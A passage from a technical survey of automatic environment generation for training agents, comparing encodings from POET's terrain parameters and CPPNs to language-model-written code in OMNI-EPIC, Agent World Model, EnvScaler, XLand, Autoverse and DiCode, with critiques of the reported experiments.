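which is flat ground or a steady slope. Mutations then change the weights and add or remove nodes and connections. Each node applies one of five functions: identity, sine, sigmoid, square or hyperbolic tangent. If a mutation adds a sine node, the network might compute

y = wx + b + a sin(kx)

which puts regular hills on the slope. Passing the output of one sine node into another makes the hills irregular. Each weight still has to lie between −10 and 10, but the network can have any number of nodes, so the description has no maximum length. In theory, according to Wang and colleagues, a CPPN can express any landscape at any resolution.

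The landscapes in their runs included jagged ground, steep drops and obstacles with fine surface detail. Agents learned to brace for landing after a long fall, which they had little reason to do on the old courses.

However, the old novelty score did not work with the new encoding, because a CPPN's weights do not describe the course directly as POET's vector did. Two networks with different structures can produce the same hill, and adding one node may reshape the whole landscape. Wang and colleagues therefore needed a way to compare courses that did not depend on the encoding.

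### Comparing courses by how agents rank

Their solution compares courses by how well different agents do on them. They call it PATA-EC, for Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization. To characterize a course, the system

1. runs every current and archived agent on it and records the scores;
2. clips very low and very high scores, so that all clear failures count alike and so do all easy successes;
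3. replaces the scores with ranks, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.

The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks. A course's novelty is again its average distance to its five nearest neighbours.

Suppose there are three agents. The first walks efficiently but keeps its feet low, the second is average, and the third walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it over stumps. On flat ground their ranks might be (0.5, 0, −0.5), and on a course with high stumps (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is

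√(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

A second flat course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance zero from the first, however different its network looks.

This measure can also grow further than the old one. Each new agent adds an entry to the list, so the number of possible orders rises from 6 with three agents to more than 3.6 million with ten.

Wang and colleagues tested PATA-EC with the old encoding, where they could compare it with the hand-designed score. It produced equally diverse and difficult courses but took 82.4 per cent more computation. They considered the increase reasonable, since the hand-designed score was made specifically for this task and probably performed about as well as any could. They also changed the rules so that an agent could take over a course only by beating the highest of the current agent's five most recent scores, both before and after a step of tuning. With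 this change alone, POET reached the same results with 79.7 per cent of its original computation.

The definition of PATA-EC doesn't include stumps or gaps, but other choices by the designer still affect it. The agents' ranks depend on the reward and on what the walker's body can do. If patches of mud slowed every agent equally, their ranks would stay the same and the muddy course would not count as new.

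Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, also object that PATA-EC requires a population of trained agents, which takes a lot of computation and rules out methods that train only one. They add that it doesn't check whether a course leads the agent into situations it has rarely met. Their alternative fits a statistical model to the combinations of state and action that a single agent has recently experienced, and gives a new course a high score if the agent's experiences there are improbable under that model. In the mud example, this method could detect the difference if the agent's movements changed enough.

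### Counting courses that are new and solved

To find out whether a system keeps inventing, Wang and colleagues count what they call the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions. When the system creates it, it must be neither too hard nor too easy, judged against all the agents from the run so far. Some agent must also solve it eventually. An impossible course therefore adds nothing, and neither does one that an old agent already finds easy. (Faldor and colleagues later adapted the count for OMNI-EPIC.)

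The original and enhanced systems each ran five times, for 60,000 iterations per run. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The counts were similar at first, but the original system's count flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced system's count kept rising to the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the old encoding, which they call "intrinsically capped". This is plausible, but the enhanced system changed the encoding, the characterization and the transfer rule at once. Their separate tests give the claim a little support, since each of the other two changes produced the same range of courses as before when used with the old encoding. But those tests measured diversity and difficulty, not whether ANNECS kept rising over 60,000 iterations. Running the new algorithm with the old encoding for the full length of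 a run would have been the most useful extra comparison. The old algorithm could not have been run with the new encoding, because the old novelty score needs a fixed list of features to compare.

Even with the CPPN encoding, the agent can become the bottleneck. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40. Its ANNECS count began to rise more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. A version with smaller agent networks solved far fewer courses, while one whose networks could grow kept a steady pace. They conclude that a network of fixed size eventually lacks the capacity for harder courses. However, they ran each method only twice, and the version with growing networks also used a different training algorithm and many more trial episodes.

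### Endless terrain is still terrain

The CPPN gives one height for each position, so it can't produce a landscape with two surfaces at the same x, such as a tunnel, an overhanging cliff or a bridge that the walker could pass under. The ground also never moves during an episode, because the network has no input for time. The new encoding removes only one of the exclusions in the table above, the limit on gap width. The walker still can't turn a corner or pick anything up, and it is still rewarded for moving forward.

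The engine narrows the range further, because it samples the network at only a limited number of points. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette, 2023) borrows Enhanced POET's settings for generating terrain and samples each network at 200 positions, so the simulator receives only 200 heights, however elaborate the network becomes. *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* (Zhou and Vanschoren, 2022) extends the approach to three-dimensional terrain, but the generator still proposes only ground to walk on.

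Wang and colleagues thought the slowdown after 30,000 iterations only meant that harder obstacle courses took longer to learn. But they also thought the system would inevitably run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross, and that ANNECS would then stop rising. They considered the algorithm itself arguably unbounded, but thought it lacked a domain without such a limit.

Researchers still use fixed parameter spaces, partly because a short list of numbers makes experiments easy to compare. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) describes terrain for four-legged robots with eight numbers between 0 and 1, covering slopes, stairs, bumps, trenches and blocks. It uses this encoding to compare fourteen ways of choosing terrain on five simulated robots, with 350 training runs in total. No method was among the best on every robot and every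 set of test terrains.

The same parameter ranges can be reasonable for one robot body and far too wide for another. In an experiment with five robots, the ranges were chosen so that random terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for one of them. On terrain drawn from the full ranges, the best method succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time with that robot and 19.1 per cent with a second. No method exceeded 5 per cent with any of the other three.

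Named parameters also make it easy to test one feature at a time. Gilewicz and colleagues increased a single feature, such as trench width, while leaving the others flat, and recorded the largest value at which the robot still succeeded half the time. These values show what each robot can handle, in centimetres and degrees. A CPPN has no weight that stands for trench width, so a tester would have to build such a series of courses separately.

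## Environments written as program code

Neither version of POET can produce a moving platform, but a program can make a platform move with one line that sets its position at each time step. Doors, buttons and new ways of earning reward are about as easy to add, and nobody has to extend a list of features first. The difficulty is getting a machine to write programs that work and are worth training on.

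### Two precursors

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed searching a space of this breadth well before language models could write code. *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes a system that invents its own problems in order to become a more general problem solver, and Schmidhuber (2013), in *PowerPlay*, sets out the method in full. In each round, the system looks for a pair consisting of a new task and a modified version of its current solver. A candidate program computes both and must then demonstrate that

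- the old solver cannot solve the new task;
- the modified solver can;
- the modified solver can still solve every earlier task.

The system accepts the first pair that passes, then begins the next round. Each task comes with its own test of success, which can be a program that inspects the record of what the solver did. In the most general version, a task can be anything a computer can describe. A user can restrict the tasks, for instance to having a robot arm reach a target without hitting an obstacle.

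The encoding could therefore express an extremely wide range of tasks, but searching it was slow. One version of PowerPlay can give a program of L bits a prior probability of 2^(−L). The search keeps doubling a time limit and runs the program only once the limit has reached 2^L steps, which is about a million for a 20-bit program. A hundred characters of ordinary code take up 800 bits, and 2^800 steps is far beyond any computer. The system can reuse its earlier code, which shortens some descriptions a great deal, but it still favours tasks that are quick to find and check. Early tasks may be as trivial as copying an input. None of the three conditions requires a task to be useful, so Schmidhuber suggests that people regularly insert their own tasks to steer the system.

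A language model trained on human code can avoid the slow search. Lehman and colleagues' model repaired five bugs in one edit, and their main experiment used the same approach to evolve robot bodies. Each Python program built a two-dimensional walker out of masses and springs, and the model proposed edits to the program. The system sorted the walkers into a grid by height, width and mass, and kept the walker in each cell that travelled furthest. After about a million edits per run, runs from most of the four hand-written starting programs had filled nearly all of the 1,728 cells. The model had seen no such walkers in its original training. But the programs described only the walkers' bodies, and the ground in this experiment was always flat.

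### How OMNI-EPIC writes an environment

Faldor and colleagues had language models write the environments. Their system keeps an archive of tasks, each with an English description and a Python program, and starts from three tasks that people described. It then repeats the following cycle.

1. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it: five that an agent has learned and five that an agent has failed.
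2. A language model reads these and describes a new task in English. The prompt asks for something interesting that the robot could learn with its current skills.
3. A language model turns the description into a Python program.
4. If the program doesn't run, the system sends the error message back to the model for repair. After five failed attempts, it drops the task.
5. Another model compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting. The prompt counts a task as interesting if it is, for example, novel, surprising, useful or fun to watch.
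6. An agent trains on the task for two million time steps, starting from the policy that an earlier agent learned on the most similar solved task.
7. A generated success function determines whether the agent has learned the task. If it hasn't, a model can revise the environment, perhaps by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the agent tries again. The task then enters the archive as learned or failed.

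Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, wrote the descriptions and the programs, and GPT-4o judged which tasks were interesting.

In one run, the first generated task was a bridge with moving segments. Two platforms stand 20 metres apart, and five coloured segments between them rise and fall out of step with each other. The robot has to cross by timing its jumps. The program defines the task in five functions:

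| Function | What it does in the bridge task |
|---|---|
| Reset | Puts the robot on the first platform and sets the clock to zero |
| Step | Carries out the robot's action, advances the clock and moves the segments |
| Reward | Pays the robot for staying on the bridge or platforms and for getting closer to the far side |
| Termination | Ends the episode if the robot falls |
| Success | Tests whether the robot has reached the far platform |

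With the segments numbered from 0 to 4, the line that moves segment i amounts to

`height = 1.0 * sin(2 * pi * (time + 0.4 * i) / 2.0)`

so each segment travels a metre up and a metre down every two seconds, and neighbouring segments can be almost 1.2 metres apart in height. A small change to this line would make the segments slide sideways or speed up as the episode goes on.

The program does not match the English description exactly. The description makes each segment 3 metres long, but five such segments would cover only 15 of the 17 metres between the edges of the platforms. The program divides the 17 metres by five, so each segment is 3.4 metres long. This correction is sensible, but someone who read only the description would have a slightly wrong idea of the environment.

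The agent learned to cross the bridge. The system later combined the moving segments with the gaps from one of the starting tasks, and an agent that started from the policy learned on the first bridge learned that version too. Failures also affected what the system proposed. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the later platform tasks it proposed did not involve pushing. After another agent failed an obstacle course, the next course had fewer obstacles.

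### What the runs produced

Training an agent on each task takes about an hour on two graphics processors, so Faldor and colleagues skipped training in their longest run, which lasted 200 iterations. The system instead recorded every accepted task as learned. The tasks included scoring past a moving goalkeeper, dodging balls from automatic launchers, and finding and rescuing a person in a two-storey building. Many involved moving objects, although none of the three starting tasks did.

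The moving objects, which Faldor and colleagues present as a sign of how far the system departed from its starting point, are weaker evidence of invention than they seem. The prompt mentions moving objects and includes an instruction to be specific about how they move. The hand-written example programs also include a boat that carries the robot across lava once the robot presses a button. The model still had to devise the particular tasks, which use movement in many different ways.

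In the same run, the prompt failed to exclude some tasks it was meant to rule out. The published prompt states that the robot cannot grab, carry or stack objects, and instructs the model not to suggest tasks that need those skills. The model still proposed one task in which the robot must lift a heavy ball and carry it back to the start, and another in which it stacks dishes in a restaurant. With training switched off, the system recorded both tasks as learned.

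Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness filter rejected 1. These counts rely on the generated success functions, and human viewers agreed with those functions 72.7 per cent of the time. Across five repetitions of 25 tasks, starting from earlier policies raised the median success rate to 63.2 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for agents that started from scratch with the same amount of training.

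Three further runs each changed how the system proposes tasks:

| Change to the system | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
| Prompt does not ask for learnable tasks | 0 |

All of these runs used Python code for the same simulator, so the same environments were possible in each and only the proposals differed. The last comparison isn't entirely fair because the replacement prompt also asked for rich environments with many different objects, which probably made the tasks harder. Only one run of each kind is shown, so some of the other differences could be due to chance.

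To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one that had no archive and one that had no notion of interestingness. They converted each task's description and code into a vector with a text-embedding model, reduced the vectors to two dimensions and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks occupied. The full system filled the most cells, even on a coarser grid. They call the difference statistically significant, but they ran each version only three times. Even if all three runs of one version beat all three of another, there is a 1 in 20 chance of that happening by luck. The measure also compares text, so two programs that describe the same environment in different words could fall into different cells.

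A second measure counts environments that are new, eventually solved, and judged interesting by a language model. It extends ANNECS, which requires only the first two conditions. In five training runs of each version, the full system scored highest, and its count was still rising at the end. The extra condition did not change the full system's count, as expected, since its tasks had already passed a similar test. Faldor and colleagues describe the steady rise as a new high point for open-ended algorithms. But the detailed run attempted only 22 tasks. The original POET's count also rose at first and flattened only after about 20,000 iterations, and the OMNI-EPIC runs were too short to show a similar plateau.

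None of these experiments compared OMNI-EPIC with a generator that fills in a fixed list of parameters. The results show that the archive and the interestingness filter help a system that writes code, but not how much writing code helps. A direct test would have the same language model choose parameter values in one condition and write programs in the other, with the same robot and amount of training, and then test both sets of agents on tasks from neither source. OMNI-EPIC also trained a separate agent for each task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test how well the agents generalise. The bridge does show that code can produce an environment that an agent can learn and that POET's encodings cannot describe.

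### What stayed fixed

Every OMNI-EPIC environment in these experiments ran in one physics simulator, PyBullet, and used one robot, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. The robot had six actions: do nothing, move forward, move backward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise and jump. Its inputs were its joint positions, its joint velocities and a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. Faldor and colleagues say that their method works with any robot, and that they chose this one because its few actions make learning faster.

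Six actions are less restrictive here than they would be in POET, because the program can determine what the actions lead to. In the lava task, touching a button starts a boat. A program could, in principle, paint a chessboard on the floor and treat a jump on a square as a move, so the robot could play chess. The program could not give the robot a sense of smell unless it also changed what the robot observes.

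The restriction to one simulator and one robot is also only a soft bound, unless something outside the program enforces it. Each generated program begins by loading a numerical library and a base class that contains the robot, and the prompt instructs the model not to change those lines. But Python lets a program load other software from inside any function. POET's restriction to its own walker and simulator was a hard bound, because it encoded environments as lists of numbers, which cannot load software.

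Faldor and colleagues want to remove the restriction altogether by letting the system install, modify or write simulators, though they expect this to require more capable language models. The generator would then choose or write the engine as well, so the designer could no longer tell in advance from the engine's limits which environments are possible.

### Generating software for agents to use

By 2026, much of the work on generated code had moved from robots to language-model agents that use software. In their survey of agentic environments, Li and colleagues describe a shift from building environments around existing tasks, to building them from real-world material, to generating them from scratch. They think each step widens the range of environments.

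Agent World Model generates environments almost from scratch. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to create 1,000 environments, each imitating an application such as an online shop or a booking service. The language model GPT-5 carries out most of the pipeline's stages.

1. **Scenarios.** The model starts from the names of 100 popular websites and invents further applications. Filters remove near-duplicates and applications that only display content, such as news sites, and limit how many can belong to one category.
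2. **Tasks.** For each application, the model writes ten things that a user might want done, such as changing an order.
3. **Database.** The model designs the tables that the tasks require and fills them with invented records, so that an order exists before anyone asks to change it.
4. **Tools.** The model first specifies the operations that an agent can call and then writes the Python code behind them. Each call reads or changes the database.
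5. **Verification.** For each task, the model writes code that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. A language model combines this evidence with a record of the attempt and decides the reward.

The pipeline runs the generated databases and code and returns any errors to the model, for up to five rounds, much as OMNI-EPIC does. The average environment has 35 tools, 18.5 database tables and almost 2,000 lines of code, and generating 100 environments costs about $57. Many environments still contain bugs, and about 4 per cent of attempts during training hit an environment error.

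In every environment, the agent interacts only by listing the available tools, calling one and reading the response. A generated environment can therefore offer almost any operation on stored information, but the agent cannot steer a vehicle by camera or click a button on a screen. Human designers also decided that every application would keep its data in an SQL database, that the user would already be logged in, and that a completed task would earn 1 point and a partly completed one 0.1.

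Wang, Xu and colleagues found no near-duplicate functions across environments and almost no overlap in tool names. But all 1,000 environments have the same basic form of a database with tools for querying and changing it, just as the delivery robot's parameter space could only produce corridors. The researchers also ran the pipeline with three different language models, and the average distance between the resulting environments was 0.34, 0.31 and 0.35. They conclude that the diversity comes from the design of the pipeline and not from the model. If that is right, the people who design the pipeline still largely determine how varied the environments are, even though a model writes all the code.

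Wang, Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on 526 of the environments. The middle-sized model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 out of 100 on a test of calling software functions correctly, and its success rate rose from 6.7 to 11.2 per cent on a test with real tool servers. When they trained the smallest model on only 10 environments, its performance dropped sharply. It did much better with 100 and better again with 526, which fits the gains that Zeng and colleagues found from larger collections of reasoning problems.

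One of their comparisons tests two kinds of encoding. They trained another set of agents on the same tasks and tools, but had GPT-5 imitate each application instead of running its code. The agents trained on real code had higher overall scores on all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, although some of the differences were small. The comparison favors code because the pipeline had already selected applications that a program can represent exactly, so it doesn't contradict the Qwen Team's good results from simulating web search, which is much harder to program.

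### Starting from existing tasks

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang et al., 2026) builds similar environments but finds their themes differently. It takes two existing collections of tool-use tasks and asks a language model what kind of application each task would need. A request to move a flight, for example, implies a booking system. After near-duplicates are removed, the model plans what information each application stores, what rules it follows and what tools it offers, and writes all of this as a single Python class.

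Two further models test the result. One calls the tools, sometimes with deliberate mistakes such as deleting a file that doesn't exist, and the other reads the code and checks whether the response was correct. Song and colleagues discard any environment that passes fewer than 85 of 100 such tests. The final set has 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios. Each scenario has its own starting data, task and checks on the final state, and the agent's reward is the share of those checks that it passes.

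Environments built from existing tasks depend on what those task collections contain, which may affect what agents learn. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared agents trained with EnvScaler and with their own system, Agent World Model. In conversations with customers, the middle-sized EnvScaler model succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time, against 33.5 per cent for theirs. On the function-calling test, however, it scored only 36.8, compared with 53.8 for the same model without EnvScaler training. They suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with the customer-service benchmark. EnvScaler's training conversations with a simulated user may also explain the results, since Agent World Model doesn't train for conversation.

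Model-written code has greatly reduced what people must specify by hand, but they still make several choices that apply to every environment in a collection:

| | OMNI-EPIC | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Three task descriptions and some example programs | 100 website names | Two collections of existing tasks |
| Kind of environment | Physical tasks for one robot | Applications with an SQL database | Applications written as a Python class |
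| What the agent can do | Six movements | Call tools | Call tools and, in some training, talk to a simulated user |
| What the models write | World, reward, ending and success check | Tasks, data, tools and verification code | Rules, data, tools, tasks and final-state checks |
| Whether the agent's results shape later proposals | Yes | No | No |

As the last row shows, OMNI-EPIC uses earlier successes and failures to choose its next task, whereas the two newer systems produce a collection first and train agents on it afterwards. Wang, Xu and colleagues list this fixed process as a limitation of their work and suggest that a trained agent could eventually help write new environments.

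## Formats between parameters and free code

Several systems use formats that fall between a short list of numbers, as in POET, and a general programming language, as in OMNI-EPIC. These formats differ mainly in which parts of an environment the generator may change. In the PAIRED mazes, it could change only the layout. Less restrictive formats also let it change the goal, the rules of the world or what the agent observes.

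### Goals and rules from a fixed vocabulary

XLand, DeepMind's three-dimensional environment for training agents, lets the generator combine ready-made parts. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes an XLand task as a world, a game and any other players. The world is a floor plan with objects on it. The game gives each player a goal, which is a true-or-false statement such as "the yellow sphere is near the black cube". A player earns reward only while its goal is true.

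In XLand 2.0, the rules of the world can vary too. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added what they call production rules. Each one has a condition and a list of objects, for example

`near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube`

When the condition becomes true, the engine replaces the sphere and the first cube with a purple cube. A task can have several such rules, and it can hide some or all of their content from the player, who must then experiment to find out which objects combine. The team describes these rules as a domain-specific language, a small language that can describe only one kind of thing.

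The team puts the number of possible tasks at over 10⁴⁰. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how a small vocabulary can get there. Suppose there are 40 kinds of object and 5 relations such as "near". A condition picks one relation and two objects, which gives 5 × 40 × 40 = 8,000 possibilities. If every rule also picks two objects to appear, there are

8,000 × 40 × 40 = 12.8 million

possible rules. Six different rules, plus one more condition as the goal, already make about 5 × 10⁴³ games, all on the same floor plan. Many of these would be equivalent or unsolvable, but a figure of 10⁴⁰ is plausible. An agent that trained on a billion different tasks would still see no more than one in 10³¹ of them.

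All these tasks still have a lot in common. The player always sees the world through a first-person camera, a production rule can only make objects disappear and appear, and each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. No combination of parts gives the player a new action or changes how objects fall.

Within those limits, a vocabulary of this kind can cover many tasks that people designed separately. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) describes a two-dimensional grid version. Its developers also used it to rebuild most of the tasks, apart from those that involve language, in MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid puzzles. One rebuilt task requires the agent to find a key and open a door.

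The Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent on tasks from XLand 2.0 and then gave it new ones, including some handwritten tasks. The agent worked out the hidden rules within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. This is good evidence that a composed vocabulary can teach an agent to experiment. But the new tasks used the same vocabulary as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do in a world with other kinds of rules.

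### Filling in a template

*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a blank configuration file to fill in. The file is in JSON, a common text format for named settings, and its fields include the terrain, the agent's starting items and the chance of finding certain objects. The model also explains what each environment should teach, which helps people follow its choices.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. Many achievements require earlier ones. For instance, the agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and it needs stone to make the pickaxe. An agent that starts with the pickaxe can practise mining iron straight away.

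Training ran in four cycles. In each, GPT-4 filled in several templates, and the agent trained for 120,000 steps in the resulting environments and another 120,000 in the ordinary game. Zala and colleagues then measured how often the agent reached each achievement there and gave GPT-4 those success rates for the next cycle. The agent finished with a million steps in the ordinary game.

The agent scored 32.2 per cent on Crafter's standard measure, a kind of average of success rates across all 22 achievements. The same agent scored 26.4 per cent when it took the same total number of steps, all in the ordinary game. A stronger learning method improved from 31.8 to 35.3 per cent. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

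A template is essentially a parameter space with descriptive names, so it strictly limits what the model can propose. The model can make iron easier to find, but it can't invent a new metal if there is no field for one. Zala and colleagues still got a clear improvement from this narrow format while calling the language model only four times during all of training.

### A small language for game rules

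*Autoverse* (Earle and Togelius, 2024) lets the generator write rules without a list of ready-made relations. It is a domain-specific language for single-player games on a two-dimensional grid. A game consists of a starting map and a set of rewrite rules. Each rule has an input pattern and an output pattern, both small patches of tiles. Wherever the input pattern appears on the map, the engine replaces it with the output pattern at the next time step. For example, a lava rule could remove the player whenever the player and a lava tile share a cell.

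To apply a rule whose input pattern contains n tiles, the engine counts how many of those tiles are present at each position on the map and computes

match = max(0, count − n + 1)

For a pattern of three tiles, the result is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The engine then replaces the pattern at every match. Image-recognition networks use the same kind of calculation, so a graphics processor can run many games at once.

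The generator is an evolutionary algorithm that starts from a maze in which the player eats food, with a few blank rules and unused tile types. Random mutations change the tiles in the map and in the rules, as well as the reward for each rule. Earle and Togelius give the example of a blank rule that mutates until a wall turns into food whenever the player pushes against it. The best strategy in that game is to eat the walls. Mutation can also reverse the sign of a reward, so two games with otherwise identical rules can have opposite goals.

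The language can express mazes, dungeon games and box-pushing puzzles. In these experiments, though, a tile was either present or absent, so no rule could refer directly to a quantity such as the depth of water. Earle and Togelius sketch an extension that would allow such rules. The language also has no smooth movement, and the player can only turn left or right or go forward.

Most of the games that evolved were chaotic, with most tiles changing at every step. This may be partly because the algorithm favoured games in which an automatic search had to visit many states before it found the best solution. In a chaotic game the search rarely reaches the same state twice, so it visits many states, and the game scores well whether or not an agent could learn anything from it. Clune had worried that very expressive encodings would mostly produce useless environments, and this happened here even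 though the language was fairly small.

Earle and Togelius also trained agents to imitate the solutions that the search found. On new games, agents that could read the rules scored 166 on average, against 152 for agents that could not. They conclude that the rules differ enough between games that agents need to know them. But the reported margin on each score was about 16 points, so the results support this conclusion only weakly.

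### Specifications that become code

Autoverse's engine runs the description directly, while *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language only as an intermediate step. A language model turns a theme into a written description of a world, then turns that description into a structured file in the small language. The file has separate parts for the rules, what the agent may observe and how the world looks to the agent. Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software, then turn the file into a program.

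The separation makes it easy to change one part and keep the rest. The same rules can appear as text or pictures, and the agent may see the whole world or only its surroundings. Some worlds have deliberately misleading descriptions, in which poison restores health and water reduces it, so an agent that relies on the words' usual meanings will do badly.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues started from 100 themes and had 65 environments left after automatic checks. They picked 36 of these to test language models. The programs average about 470 lines, and each environment costs about $4 to generate. Half of the 36 give a single reward for success, and the other half let the agent collect points along the way. The seven models tested earned between 12 and 49 per cent of the available reward.

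AutoEnv's structured file guides what the coding agents build but doesn't strictly limit it, because they write ordinary code and could misread the file or add something it doesn't mention. In Autoverse, by contrast, a game can't contain anything that the rule language lacks, because the engine reads nothing else.

*Terrarium* (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) uses a similar intermediate step for the kind of software environments that Agent World Model and EnvScaler generate. The system researches a real application by searching the web and having an agent click through its screens. It then writes a specification of what the application can do, which information it stores and which operations an agent may call. The system checks this specification and then freezes it, and the code must follow it. Any gaps in the research are filled with features typical of such applications, so the generated environment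 may differ from the real application.

The suite contains 275 applications and 13,344 tasks. After training on it, a small Qwen3 model improved from 33 to 57 per cent on a test of customer-service conversations. Wu and colleagues also found that results improved as they increased the number of applications from 35 to 275. Versions of the same model trained with EnvScaler and Agent World Model scored 44 and 32 per cent on the customer-service test. The three systems differ in their tasks, rewards and training as well as in their specifications, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the specification contributed.

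### Code that sets up a fixed game

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on intermediate formats. Its system, DiCode, has a language model write environments in Python, as does OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and Cully also worked on. DiCode's purpose is narrower: all its environments are variants of one existing game, Craftax, and the aim is to train an agent that plays the ordinary version well. Zhang, Kong and colleagues recommend generating variants around a single target when an agent will only ever work in one environment.

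Craftax is a larger relative of Crafter and has nine floors. The player has to eat, drink and sleep, make tools and armour, and fight stronger monsters on the lower floors. Its 67 achievements are worth between 1 and 8 points each, and 226 in total.

For each variant, which Mitsides and colleagues call a level, the model writes a program that sets three things:

- **The starting world.** The program can call 15 ready-made functions that place blocks and monsters, choose the starting floor and equip the player.
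- **The rules.** The program can change 12 numbers, such as how much damage monsters do and how quickly the player gets hungry. These have lower limits but no upper limits.
- **The goal.** The program lists one or more of the game's existing achievements. The level ends in success when the agent has them all.

In Mitsides and colleagues' interface, the starting world is written in code, but the rules can be changed only through parameters and the goals come from a fixed vocabulary. The model can make a zombie hit five times as hard by changing one number, but according to its instructions it can't rewrite how the game processes actions, so it can't make zombies fly. Mitsides and colleagues describe the interface as highly expressive and write that the generated code redefines the rules of interaction, which is true only in the limited sense that the code can change the rules' parameters.

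One published level shows this limit. Its description, which the model writes before the code, puts a ladder at a particular position and two gnome warriors near the bottom of it. None of the 15 functions can move a ladder, so the program places the gnomes around the planned position and leaves the ladder wherever the game's random terrain puts it. The level still runs, but it doesn't quite match its description.

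Some of DiCode's other limits are soft, as in OMNI-EPIC, because Python would let the generated program replace parts that the model isn't asked to write, including the test for success.

The formats now compare as follows:

| Format | Example | What the generator can change | What it cannot describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | PAIRED mazes | Positions of the agent, goal and blocks | A door, or a goal other than reaching a place |
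| Fixed vocabulary | XLand 2.0 | Layout, goals, and rules that swap objects for others | New relations, actions or physics |
| Template | EnvGen | Terrain, starting items and the chance of finding objects | Anything without a field in the template |
| Rule language | Autoverse | Layout, tile rules and the reward for each rule | Quantities, smooth movement or a second player |
| Specification turned into code | AutoEnv | Rules, rewards, observations and appearance | Little in principle, since coding agents write the program |
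| Code for a fixed engine | DiCode | Starting world, 12 rule settings, and goals made of existing achievements | New items, mechanics or achievements |

The table is only roughly ordered from narrow to wide. DiCode's generator writes Python, yet it can't make a wall turn into food, which takes a single rule in Autoverse. Autoverse can't describe Craftax, with its nine floors, hunger, armour and spells. As in the corridor example, what a generator can propose depends as much on the engine as on the language.

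### Getting the agent to pursue the goal

Generated levels keep the ordinary Craftax rewards, including those for easy things such as collecting wood or eating. Agents collected these rewards instead of working towards the level's goal, so a level designed to teach armour-making taught nothing that the ordinary game didn't. This also misled the generator, because a level whose goal the agent ignored looked the same as one that was too hard.

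Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus B for completing the goal. In training round t, the reward in a generated level is

reward = ordinary reward + B_t if the agent completes the goal

B_t = max(d, 2 × R_(t−1))

where R_(t−1) is the agent's average total reward in the ordinary game during the previous round and d is a fixed minimum. The ordinary reward leaves out achievements that the starting world has already provided, so an agent that begins with a pickaxe earns nothing for having made one. If the agent averages 20 points in the ordinary game, the bonus is 40 (assuming d is lower than that). It has to be large because completing the goal ends the episode, and with it the chance to collect other rewards. The agent also receives a list of the achievements that make up the current goal.

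Each new level builds on an earlier one, its parent. A level can be a parent if the agent completes it at least half the time and completes its existing children, if any, less than a quarter of the time. The system favours eligible parents with high learnability, p(1 − p). The language model receives the parent's description, the agent's results on that level and the agent's success rate for each achievement in the ordinary game. It then describes a new level and writes the program. About 60 per cent of the programs work, and the system discards the rest without trying to repair them.

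In one case, the agent had to make iron armour and go down to the next floor in the parent level. It started with exactly enough iron and coal, next to a crafting table and a furnace. Once the agent could do this reliably, the model wrote a child level with the same two aims but without the iron, the coal, the table or the furnace, so the agent had to find or build them all.

The ordinary game always gets 20 per cent of the training. When new levels are ready, they get 53 per cent and older levels get 27 per cent. The fixed 20 per cent keeps the agent in practice at the game that matters and shows the generator which skills the agent still lacks there.

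### What the wider format added

Mitsides and colleagues trained each agent for two billion steps, with eight random seeds for the main methods and five for the modified versions of DiCode. They then tested the agents on 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game.

| Version | What the model can change | Information about the agent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DiCode | World, rule settings and goal | Yes | 48.55 |
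| Parent level picked at random | World, rule settings and goal | Yes | 46.44 |
| Much smaller language model | World, rule settings and goal | Yes | 44.38 |
| Goals only | Goal | Yes | 42.82 |
| No feedback | World, rule settings and goal | No | 41.12 |
| Ordinary training | No generated levels | – | 41.59 |

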